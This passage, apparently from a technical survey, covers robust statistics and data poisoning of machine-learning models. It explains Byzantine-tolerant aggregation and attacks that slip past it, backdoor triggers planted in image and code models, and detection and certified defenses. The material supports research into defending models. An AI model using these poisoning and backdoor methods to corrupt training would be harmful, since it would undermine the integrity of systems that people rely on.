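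Lai and colleagues instead divide the space into two halves, one with the directions of most variance and one with those of least. Once the method removes the most distant points, the attacker cannot inflate the variance in more than half of the directions, so the plain mean is accurate in the low-variance half. The method then repeats this on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, its error is of order ε√log d, which still grows with the dimension, but very slowly. Their program handled 5,000 records of 500 numbers in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

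### The smallest error anyone can guarantee

The smallest achievable error depends on what the analyst can assume about the honest data. Hopkins and colleagues prove that if the analyst assumes only that the variance is at most 1, no method can achieve an error better than order √ε. Their proof uses two possible honest distributions. The first always produces 0. The second produces 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its mean is √ε and its variance is 1−ε. With ε = 0.10, the second distribution produces 3.16 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.316 and its variance is 0.9.

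An analyst who receives such data cannot tell whether they all come honestly from the second distribution, or whether the honest data come from the first and an attacker added every 3.16. The true mean is 0.316 if nobody attacked and 0 if someone did, so any estimate can be wrong by at least 0.158. The difference of 0.316 is the shift of √ε from the variance calculation, even though the honest data in the attacked case do not vary at all.

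For Gaussian data, the two overlapping bell curves give a lower bound of order ε on the error. It holds in any dimension, since the attacker can shift the data along only one axis. A third class, in between, contains all distributions with variance 1 whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, including lopsided ones. Two members of this class can differ only in a tail with probability ε and still have means about ε√log(1/ε) apart, so no method can achieve an error of smaller order.

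The known results compare as follows, with constants left out:

| Honest data | The attacker can | Best error with unlimited computing time | Best error of known fast methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | Replace | √ε | √ε |
| Variance 1, tails no heavier than Gaussian | Replace | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | Add | ε | ε |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | Replace | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

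The filter described above does not achieve the third row's order ε. In a single direction, it can safely delete a point only if the point lies about √log(1/ε) or more from the rest. An attacker who adds points just inside that distance shifts the mean by order ε√log(1/ε), and the filter cannot safely delete them.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, closed this gap by examining many perpendicular directions at once. An honest point may be far out in one of them, but it is very unlikely to be far out in many. The algorithm deletes points that are far out in many directions, which removes the attacker's influence from all but a few directions. It can then search those few exhaustively, which would take too much computation in the whole space.

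This method fails against an attacker who replaces points, because such an attacker can shift the mean without raising the variance. Suppose the attacker replaces the lowest tenth of the honest values in one direction with false points at 2.19. Removing the tail lowers the variance, and the false points bring it back to 1.00, but the mean has moved by 0.39. An attacker who can only add points and has to keep the variance at 1 can move the mean by at most 0.105.

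There is evidence that no fast method can do better in the fourth row. It comes from a result about statistical query algorithms, which never see individual records but can ask for the approximate average of any function over the data. Many standard methods can work this way. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart that if the attacker can both add and delete records, any such algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries to achieve an error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε). The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of fast algorithm. The Tukey median achieves an error of order ε against the same attacker, so the obstacle is computing time, not a lack of information.

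In practice the gap is small. The factor √log(1/ε) is about 1.5 when 10% of the data are false, 2.1 when 1% are, and 3.7 when 0.0001% are.

Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, found evidence of a wider gap when analysts know only that the average fourth power of the honest deviations is bounded. With unlimited time, analysts can achieve an error of order ε^(3/4), or 0.03 instead of 0.1 at ε = 0.01. Hopkins and Li showed that extending the current approaches to beat √ε here would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, a widely studied conjecture that a certain network problem is hard. Their attacker can only add points and cannot see the sample first. An impossibility result is stronger when it holds for a weak attacker, because a stronger attacker can do everything the weak one can, whereas a guarantee is stronger when it holds against a strong attacker.

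Authors use the same name for different attackers, so comparing results takes some care. In their 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues use "strong contamination" for an attacker who sees the honest points but can only add to them. The lecture by Hopkins and colleagues treats strong contamination and Huber contamination as two names for one model, and states that an efficient algorithm achieves error of order ε for Gaussians under that model. Diakonikolas and Kane distinguish the two models, and in their account the efficient order-ε result applies only when the attacker is limited to adding points. The lecture's theorem thus combines the attacker from the last row of the table with the error from the row above it.

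### When most of the data are false

No method can guarantee a useful estimate of the mean if ε is one half or more, the same limit as for the breakdown point. The analyst can still produce a short list of candidates that includes one close to the true mean, an easier task called list-decodable estimation.

Suppose only a quarter of the data are genuine. The attacker can use the other three quarters to imitate three more populations of the same size and shape, each with a different mean. No analyst can tell which of the four means is real, but a list of all four contains it. The attacker cannot make the list much longer, because each candidate mean needs about a quarter of the data grouped around it, and there is room for only four such groups. Hopkins and colleagues show that, in general, the list has length of order 1/(1−ε).

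One trustworthy record can be enough to choose the right candidate from the list. In 100 dimensions, a single record lies about 10 from the true mean, so it is a poor estimate by itself. But suppose two candidates are 10 apart. Along the line between them, a trustworthy record typically lies within 2 of the true mean, so it is almost certainly nearer to the right candidate. An analyst with a large untrusted data set and a few verified records can therefore get a good estimate by combining them.

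The same methods apply to data without an attacker. If a data set contains k populations of equal size, we can treat any one of them as honest and the rest as corruption, with ε = 1 − 1/k. A list that works whichever population we treat as honest must contain a good estimate of each of the k means.

### Protection when nobody attacks

Strong contamination assumes an attacker who reads the whole sample, knows the analyst's method and has unlimited computing power. Diakonikolas and Kane point to data poisoning as a real threat, but many analysts have no reason to expect it. For them, the argument for robust methods is that data can be heavy-tailed, with honest extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian.

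Suppose an analyst wants an estimate whose error exceeds some limit at most once in a million samples. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, the limit for the mean of n values is about 5σ/√n. If the analyst knows only that the variance is σ², the limit rises to 1,000σ/√n, and Kamath notes that the mean does about that badly for some distributions. With 10,000 values, the limits are 0.05σ and 10σ.

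Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved that protection against an attacker also protects against an unlucky sample. Suppose an estimator makes no random choices and gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 9/10 against every attacker with a fixed budget ε. On untouched data, its answer is then acceptable with probability at least 1 − e^(−cn), for some constant c, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample size n grows.

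If an estimator withstands every attack on a sample, it succeeds on every list that differs from that sample in at most εn places. The samples on which it withstands every attack have a total probability of at least 9/10. The proof uses the surprising fact that, when samples are large, nearly every other possible sample is only a few changes away from one of these.

For example, about 90% of all sequences of 1,000 fair coin tosses contain at most 520 heads. A sequence that can't be turned into one of these by changing 100 or fewer tosses must contain at least 621 heads, and the probability of that is about one in 100 trillion.

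An answer is "acceptable" here if its error is within the bound that the estimator guarantees under attack. An analyst who plans for a large ε therefore gets very high reliability but only moderate accuracy. The best possible errors in the two problems match when ε is log(1/β)/n, where β is the chance of failure that the analyst will accept. For 10,000 values and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this ε corresponds to an attacker with about 14 false records.

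Cherapanamjeri and Lee showed that the reverse does not hold by constructing an estimator that is optimal for heavy-tailed data but that an attacker can defeat. They also showed that no general conversion can repair such estimators efficiently, because it would have to remove almost all the harmful outliers first. The theorem gives analysts who expect no attack a reason to want the same guarantee, though it doesn't make the attacker more realistic.

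Median-of-means, an older estimator for heavy-tailed data, also withstands attacks. It divides the sample at random into k blocks of equal size, averages each block, and reports the median of the averages. Suppose an attacker can replace 10 of 1,000 numbers. With 25 blocks of 40, the attacker can spoil at most 10 blocks, so the median stays within the range of the other 15 averages. Each unspoiled average has a standard deviation of σ/√40, or about 0.16σ. In general, each block can contain about 1/(2.5ε) numbers, so the error is of order √ε.

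de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that this is the best possible order for one-dimensional data with finite variance, against an attacker who sees the sample and replaces points. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussians, the estimator's error falls to order ε if the blocks are small.

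For lopsided distributions with light tails, the median of means achieves an error of only ε^(2/3), while a trimmed mean achieves ε√log(1/ε) when the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This is because the block size m affects two sources of error in opposite ways. Averages of lopsided data are still slightly lopsided, so their median misses the mean by about 1/m, which shrinks as the blocks grow. But larger blocks also mean fewer of them, so the attacker can spoil a larger share, up to εm. Since the block averages have a spread of about 1/√m, this moves their median by about εm/√m = ε√m. The two errors are equal when m = ε^(−2/3), and both are then ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01, the blocks contain about 22 numbers and the error is around 0.05σ, compared with 0.02σ for the trimmed mean (leaving out constants).

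The analyst also has to choose the block size before knowing which case applies. De Juan and Mazuelas showed that if the analyst uses the block size that is best for finite variance in general, an attacker can cause an error of order √ε even when the honest data are Gaussian. The trimmed mean does not need this adjustment, but existing proofs cover it only up to ε = 0.13, while the finite-variance guarantee for median-of-means holds up to ε = 0.4.

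## 2017 to 2026: From a shifted mean to a damaged model

Training a neural network means computing many averages. A network has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss that measures how badly it does on the training examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. Each estimate is a mean with as many coordinates as the network has parameters, so an attacker who can falsify part of it faces the problem of the previous section, but now cares about the mean only for its effect on the model.

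### One dishonest worker

Large training runs often divide the work among many computers. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker estimates the gradient from its own share of the data, and the server averages the estimates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied training with up to f Byzantine workers, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave arbitrarily, whether through a fault or because an attacker controls them. In their model, these workers know the server's rule for combining estimates, see what all the other workers send, and can coordinate.

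A single such worker can make the average equal any vector. For example, with ten workers and one parameter, suppose the nine honest workers send gradients that average 2. An attacker who wants the average to be −2, so that training moves the wrong way, sends −38. The ten gradients then sum to −20. This is the same kind of shift as in the earlier example of the income of 540, with ε = 0.1 and a false value 40 away from the truth, except that the attacker can repeat it in every round. Giving the workers fixed weights doesn't help, because the attacker can adjust the false gradient to account for them.

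The server could instead pick one of the vectors it receives, for example the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule works against one dishonest worker but not two. Suppose eight honest workers send 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and so on up to 2.7. One dishonest worker sends 92 and the other sends 12, which is the mean of all ten numbers. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the ten numbers than their mean, so the server picks 12.

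Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, ignores distant vectors. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours and uses the vector with the lowest score. With n = 10 and f = 2, each score uses six neighbours. The honest values in the middle score 1.12, while the value 12 scores 577 because its six nearest neighbours are all about 10 away. Krum's computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas checking every group of n−f workers would take exponentially long.

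Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2 and the honest workers' estimates to be fairly precise. If two of ten workers are dishonest, the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The estimate Krum chooses then points, on average, in roughly the right direction. Workers can reduce the noise by using larger batches, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

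### Small shifts that pass every check

A distance computed over many dimensions can hide a large error in one of them. If a network has a million parameters and the honest estimates vary with standard deviation 1 in each, two honest vectors have a squared distance of about 2,000,000. Changing one parameter by 100 standard deviations adds only 10,000 to that. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault made this objection to Krum in 2018, according to *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019). *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) adds that any rule that outputs one of the received vectors fails if the corruption can affect different parameters in different workers. Every vector may then contain a false number, and the server has to accept one of them whole.

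El Mhamdi and his co-authors proposed Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select n−2f vectors and then, for each parameter, averages the values nearest the median. It tolerates at most (n−3)/4 dishonest workers.

Baruch and colleagues attacked all these rules with values that look ordinary in every coordinate. The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from the corrupted workers' own data, without seeing anyone else's. All the corrupted workers then send μ + zσ for every parameter. (Their workers send updated parameters instead of gradients.)

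The limit on z comes from the median. If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, they need two honest workers with values beyond theirs to form a majority on that side. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z can be as large as 1.75, but they treat those two as a share of all 50 workers. Using only the 26 honest workers gives a limit of about 1.43. Their experiments used 1.5 or less.

In one experiment, 20% of 51 workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation while training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model lost 66% of its normal accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean, and only 28% with plain averaging.

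The formula ε‖v‖ explains why the undefended average did best. In another experiment, 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5σ, which moves the average by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36σ. If Krum picks a false vector, the parameters move by the full 1.5σ.

A rough calculation shows why Krum picks it. Suppose the d parameters vary independently with variance 1. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2d. The squared distance between a false vector with z = 1 and an honest one is also about 2d, with d from the shift and d from the honest vector's own noise. But the ten false vectors are identical, so each has nine neighbours at distance zero. Krum counts 39 neighbours here, so a false vector scores 30 × 2d = 60d and an honest one scores 39 × 2d = 78d.

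The server can't safely go back to plain averaging, because the attacker can have one of its workers send a huge vector while the others send small shifts. A defence against one of these attacks leaves the server vulnerable to the other.

### What followed for Krum

Practitioners who choose between Krum and its extension MultiKrum tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. It had no robustness proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule by the largest possible distance between its output and the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest vectors. (They work with the squares of both.)

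No rule can reduce this ratio below √(f/(n−2f)). Suppose f = 10 and, of 100 workers, 90 send 0 and ten send 1. The rule must output 0, because the 90 could be the honest workers, and they agree exactly. But the honest workers could instead be the ten who sent 1 and 80 of the others. The honest average is then 0.111 and the honest standard deviation is 0.314, so the output is off by 0.35 standard deviations. For small ε the limit is about √ε, as it was for data with bounded variance in the previous section.

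Bareilles and colleagues prove that, for the same 100 workers, Krum's worst error is between 1.09 and 2.56 standard deviations, and MultiKrum's, with m = 90, is between 0.71 and 1.62. These bounds suggest that MultiKrum has the smaller worst error, but they don't prove it because the ranges overlap. The standard deviation here is also the typical length of an honest vector's whole deviation, which grows with √d if every parameter is equally noisy. Neither rule removes the dependence on dimension that the filter removed for means.

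### How many devices can an attacker control?

In federated learning, the workers are often people's phones. Each phone trains on its owner's private data and sends only an update to the server. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticized studies of poisoning in this setting for typically assuming that 20–50% of the workers were compromised. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise 250 million phones to reach 25%.

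They consider two attackers realistic. One corrupts the data on phones before training starts, never sees the model, and might reach 0.1% of clients. The other breaks into phones, sees the current model and can send any update. This is harder to arrange, so they put the limit at 0.01% of clients. Someone able to run such a network of hacked phones could probably make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

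With plain averaging and no defence, their strongest attacks had these effects on accuracy:

| Data set | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That fits the data-poisoning column, but losing nine or ten points to one client in 10,000 is a lot. If the server picks 50 clients per round, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients takes part in only about one round in 200, but in that round the attacker's update has 2% of the weight in the average, and nothing limits its size.

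Norm-bounding is a simple way to add a limit. It shortens every update longer than τ to length τ, which is the range check from the first section applied to vectors. A share ε of false updates can then move the average by at most 2ετ. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this protects about as well as more elaborate rules. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks on the robust rules they tested mostly reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

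Elaborate aggregation rules can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. In a CIFAR-10 run with 1,000 clients and no attacker, accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, 86.2% with MultiKrum and 46.9% with Krum. Krum learns from only one client per round, even though people's phones hold different kinds of data.

The objection assumes that the service keeps out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. Their fractions don't apply to a group of 20 hospitals, where one dishonest member is already 5% of the group, but Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to keep that risk low.

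Researchers are still studying the gap between the two attackers. An attacker who controls only the data can't produce every possible update, since the update has to be the gradient of some example. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine workers damage a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data does. Its dishonest workers send the most extreme value that the server's rule will still select, much like those of Baruch and colleagues. But Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that the two kinds of attack are equivalent in some settings.

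### A small shift can do great harm

The defences so far are designed to keep a vector close to its honest value. But the owner of a model cares about the mistakes it makes, and how far the vector moves doesn't reliably predict them.

Suppose a classifier with a vocabulary of 90,000 words judges film reviews by adding up a weight for each different word, and calls a review favourable if the total is positive. If an attacker lowers every weight by 0.01, the weights move a distance of 0.01 × √90,000 = 3, and a review with 200 different words loses 2 points. Any such review that had a positive total below 2 is now called unfavourable. If the attacker instead lowers the weight of one rare word by 3, the weights move the same distance, but hardly any decisions change. If the attacker doubles every weight, the weights move a distance equal to the length of the original weight vector, but every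 decision stays the same.

The harm therefore depends on the direction of the shift and on how many inputs lie near the boundary between classes. Baruch and colleagues measured this by having all workers shift all parameters, with no defence:

| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

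A shift of half a standard deviation raises the error by 7 points on the digits and 31 points on the photographs. Knowing the maximum shift is therefore not enough to bound the error without more information about the model and the task.

### A bound on the trained model's error

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounded the damage to the model directly. The attacker sees the clean data, knows the defence and adds ε false examples for every clean one. The defender deletes outliers, then trains a classifier by minimising its total loss on the rest.

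The bound follows from the fact that the trained model has the smallest total loss. Let L(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the clean data, and let R(θ) be its largest loss on any single example that the outlier check would accept. The false examples add at most εR(θ) to the loss of θ. The trained model θ̂ does at least as well on the combined data, and its loss on the false examples can't be negative, so

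L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ) + εR(θ).

This bound holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes it lowest. Like εR in the range check on incomes, the second term is the attacker's share multiplied by the most harm that one accepted point can do.

The search also produces an attack by repeatedly finding the accepted example with the largest loss, adding it to the poisoned set and adjusting the model. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the attack and the bound are both close to the true worst case.

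Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised defence that knows the true mean of each class and deletes examples too far from it. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified limits on test error were 7% and 10%, respectively.

Adding 750 poisoned reviews, or 3%, to a set of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB raised the test error from 12% to 23%. This figure comes from an actual attack, so at least this much damage is possible. The upper bound on the damage was much higher, and the true worst case lies between the two. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's verdict, which leaves the attacker plenty of room to build harmful examples that look acceptable.

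A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may already contain false examples. With 30% poisoned data, the attacker could shift these estimates, as in the older problem of the shifted mean, and so change which examples passed the check. This raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on dogs and fish. With up to 5% poisoned data, the bounds still certified both tasks as safe.

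The certificates assume a large training set and outlier removal that barely affects the clean data. They also require a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, so they don't cover neural networks. Computing them requires clean data, so a designer can use them to compare defences in advance but not to guarantee a deployed model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes stronger attacks that get past this kind of outlier removal.

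### One prediction, or a backdoor

An attacker who wants the model to get only one chosen input wrong may prefer to leave its overall error unchanged. The false examples need not look suspicious. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* describes poisoned images from 2018 that look normal to people but make a model mistake a fish for a dog.

A backdoor affects any input that contains the attacker's trigger. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image as the trigger and shifted the parameters slightly, with z = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned between 81% and 95% of images with the square to the attacker's chosen class under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, but only 7% under plain averaging. A stronger version of the attack, tested on the digits, succeeded every time against plain averaging.

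*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes that the attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's design, but that the victim does the training. In one example, the attacker adds one coloured pixel to pictures of cars and labels them as cats. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network put about 90% of marked test images in the wrong class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%, the same as without an attack. A defender who measures only test error would not notice the attack, just as the quiz set in RONI did not detect most focused attacks on the spam filter.

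### The variance test inside a network

Tran and colleagues looked for the poisoned images with the variance test from robust statistics. The test fails on raw pixels, because photographs of cats differ so much that one odd pixel adds almost nothing to the variance. But a trained network converts each image into a list of internal values, its representation, which the last layers use to compute the class. The trigger predicts the label perfectly, so training tends to amplify it, and the representations of the poisoned images move away from those of the clean ones.

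The method computes the representations of all images with a given label and finds the direction in which these representations vary most. It scores each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, deletes the images with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch. The trace that the poisoned images leave in this direction is their spectral signature.

Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, this distance is 11σ, and false points that far away shift the class mean by 0.55σ. In general, the test finds false points that shift the mean by more than a constant times √ε, which agrees with the variance calculation for the filter.

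In the experiment with marked cars among the cats, the poisoned images moved the mean representation by 7.3, although its length changed only from 89.4 to 89.7. The largest singular value, which measures the spread in the widest direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. After deletion and retraining, the network's error rate on marked images was usually within one percentage point of a clean network's.

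The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method deletes images from all of them. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from each class. With ten classes and an assumed 250 poisoned images, it deletes 3,750 images, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. The defender also has to hold the training data, so the method can't be used when private data stay with the workers.

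The spectral signatures defense mostly fails against poisoned images that show no visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned this way. The test told the algorithm which class to search and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. The representations of the poisoned images barely differed from those of the clean ones.

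The filter for means works in a fixed space, so the attacker can choose the false points but not the coordinates in which the analyst measures them. Here the network learns those coordinates from data that include the attacker's. If the poison distorts the representation, clean and poisoned examples can lie in the same place, and the variance test then cannot detect the poison. Hopkins and colleagues list defending against such attacks as an open problem.

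*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models trained on computer code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Counting the examples an attacker needs

Some guarantees don't depend on geometry. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move any of the others. Each example that an attacker adds or deletes therefore changes at most one vote.

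Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 60 vote for cat, 30 for dog and 10 for other animals. Corrupting one model can change a vote from cat to dog, which narrows the lead of 30 by two. After 15 such changes the vote is tied at 45. If ties go to cat, the prediction withstands any 15 additions or deletions of training examples, and otherwise any 14. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one addition, which can affect two different models, so a guarantee against 15 changes covers only seven replacements.

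The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the clean data or what the attacker knows. It also covers narrow goals, because it applies to each input separately. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that these goals include backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the guarantee for half of the test images covered nine added examples. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own part. The guarantee on CIFAR-10 then rises to more than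 300 changed labels.

Later methods let the parts overlap or draw them at random. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) addresses how much these methods can gain. If a learner needs m clean examples to get an input right, N examples can train about N/m independent models, and voting can withstand a number of false examples proportional to N/m. The conjecture is that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If so, the most promising way to raise the guarantee would be to find models that learn from fewer examples.

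Voting changes how the model is trained, and its certificate may understate how much poison the model can withstand. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the exact worst case for ordinary training by writing the whole process as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker changes it, equations describe every training step, and the objective is the damage to the final model. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also keeps an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When an attack's damage equals that limit, the solver has found both the best possible attack and an exact guarantee.

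This works only for very small problems so far. The equations can describe a neural network, but the experiments use a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. Given one hour and 100 points, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for up to five changed labels. The number of ways to choose which labels to change grows from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. With six or more, the upper limit remains valid but may exceed the true worst case.

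Earlier methods that follow training step by step with approximate bounds can handle larger models, but on these small data sets they could guarantee only 0% accuracy. The exact result holds for only one random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and it assumes that the attacker knows both.

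## 2021 to 2026: What the attacker sees before corrupting the data

Unlike the attacker in the exact certificates, someone who posts false film reviews on a public website may know neither the other training examples nor the random seed. In the example of the ten incomes, seeing the data doubled the drop the attacker could expect to cause, from 4 to 8. Since 2021, theorists have worked out how much this knowledge helps an attacker in general.

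An oblivious attacker knows the honest distribution D and the analyst's method, and chooses a corrupted distribution D′ within their budget before the sample is drawn. The analyst then receives n independent draws from D′. An adaptive attacker sees all n honest draws from D before changing some of them within the same budget.

Suppose an analyst tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and raises an alarm if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker who controls 0.5% of the tosses can move the probability of heads to any value between 0.495 and 0.505. The number of heads still varies by about 50 in either direction, so the chance of an alarm stays near 1%. An adaptive attacker counts the heads and changes at most 50 tosses to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so the alarm goes off every time. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*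 (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to show that some methods need changing before they can withstand an adaptive attacker.

The analyst can prevent this by tossing the coin a million times, letting the attacker corrupt 0.5% of the tosses, and then counting the heads in a random 10,000 of them. The attacker can still set the total number of heads, but not the number in a subsample that the analyst draws afterwards, so the chance of an alarm returns to about 1%.

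### One cost function for each attacker

Additive contamination and strong contamination differ both in what the attacker can do and in what the attacker sees. To measure the value of seeing the sample, we have to compare two attackers with the same capability. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe capability by a cost function ρ(x, y), the price of changing a record x into y. (This is Gregory Valiant, not Leslie Valiant, who introduced malicious noise.) Leaving a record alone costs nothing, and an infinite cost rules a change out. An adaptive attacker can turn the honest records x₁, …, xₙ into y₁, …, yₙ if the average cost is at most 1:

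(1/n) · [ρ(x₁, y₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, yₙ)] ≤ 1.

An oblivious attacker can choose D′ if some coupling of x from D and y from D′ has an expected cost E[ρ(x, y)] of at most 1.

Under strong contamination, every change costs 1/ε. With ten incomes and ε = 0.1, one change costs 10, which averages to 1 over the ten records, so the attacker can afford exactly one. For the oblivious version, the same cost function means that D′ must lie within total variation distance ε of D. Other attackers differ only in which changes they can make:

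| Attacker | Permitted changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination | Any record into any other | 1/ε |
| Deletion | Any record into a blank | 1/ε |
| Label-only noise | The label, but not the input | 1/ε |
| Additive contamination | A blank into any record | 0 |

In the last row, the sample rather than the cost determines the attacker's budget, because a share ε of the records start out blank and the attacker fills them in.

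The range check on incomes can also be written as a cost, which is infinite for any y outside 0 to 100. A cost of |x − y|/5 covers the attacker who raised every income by 5, an attacker that the corrupted fraction could not describe. With that cost, the mean moves by at most 5, whether or not the attacker sees the list.

The attacker's goal is to make the analyst's output pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether the estimate is above 50, as often as possible. A threat model consists of a cost function, a statement of whether the attacker sees the sample, and this test.

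Authors differ on what an oblivious attacker may do. In Blanc and Valiant's framework, the attacker can commit in advance to a rule such as "change incomes above 70 to 0". The blind attacker on the ten incomes was weaker, because they had to pick a position in the list without knowing which income was there. Some of the difference between 4 and 8 therefore comes from choosing which honest values to remove, which an attacker can do without seeing the sample.

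### Methods that use only averages

In 2021 Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked whether an adaptive attacker is ever stronger than an oblivious attacker with the same cost function. If a method withstands the oblivious attacker, is there always a method that does as well against the adaptive one?

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that if a statistical query algorithm, which sees only approximate averages over the data, withstands an oblivious attacker, it also withstands one who sees the sample, without any changes to the algorithm. A large sample closely resembles the distribution it came from, so an attacker who knows the distribution can predict the averages well without seeing the sample. For example, moving the lowest tenth of a Gaussian to the far right shifts the median about the same distance whether the attacker changes a large sample or the distribution itself. As far as the researchers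 knew in 2022, every statistical method with a proof of robustness against attackers could be written as a statistical query algorithm.

They also proved the equivalence for all algorithms when the attacker can only add points, provided the analyst runs the algorithm on a random subsample of a larger sample. Huber's model, malicious noise and the adaptive version of additive contamination are therefore equivalent, up to a polynomial increase in sample size. They conjectured that subsampling works for every reasonable kind of corruption, and showed that if any method can remove the attacker's advantage from seeing the data with m records, subsampling can do it with about m².

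### Testing whether a mean is zero

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a natural problem in which seeing the sample helps the attacker a great deal. Each record holds d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. The analyst must decide whether the mean is zero or at least α away, in an unknown direction. Without an attacker, this takes about √d/α² records, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean to within α.

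Leaving out constants and logarithms, the test needs this many records against an adaptive attacker:

max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴).

Against an oblivious attacker it needs

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

The gap is widest when α and ε are both close to 1/√d. (The attacker's share has to stay somewhat below α, or no test works.) With d = 10,000 and both near 0.01, the formulas give:

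| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Test, no attacker | 1 million |
| Test, oblivious attacker | 1 million |
| Test, adaptive attacker | 100 million |
| Estimate of the mean, either attacker | 100 million |

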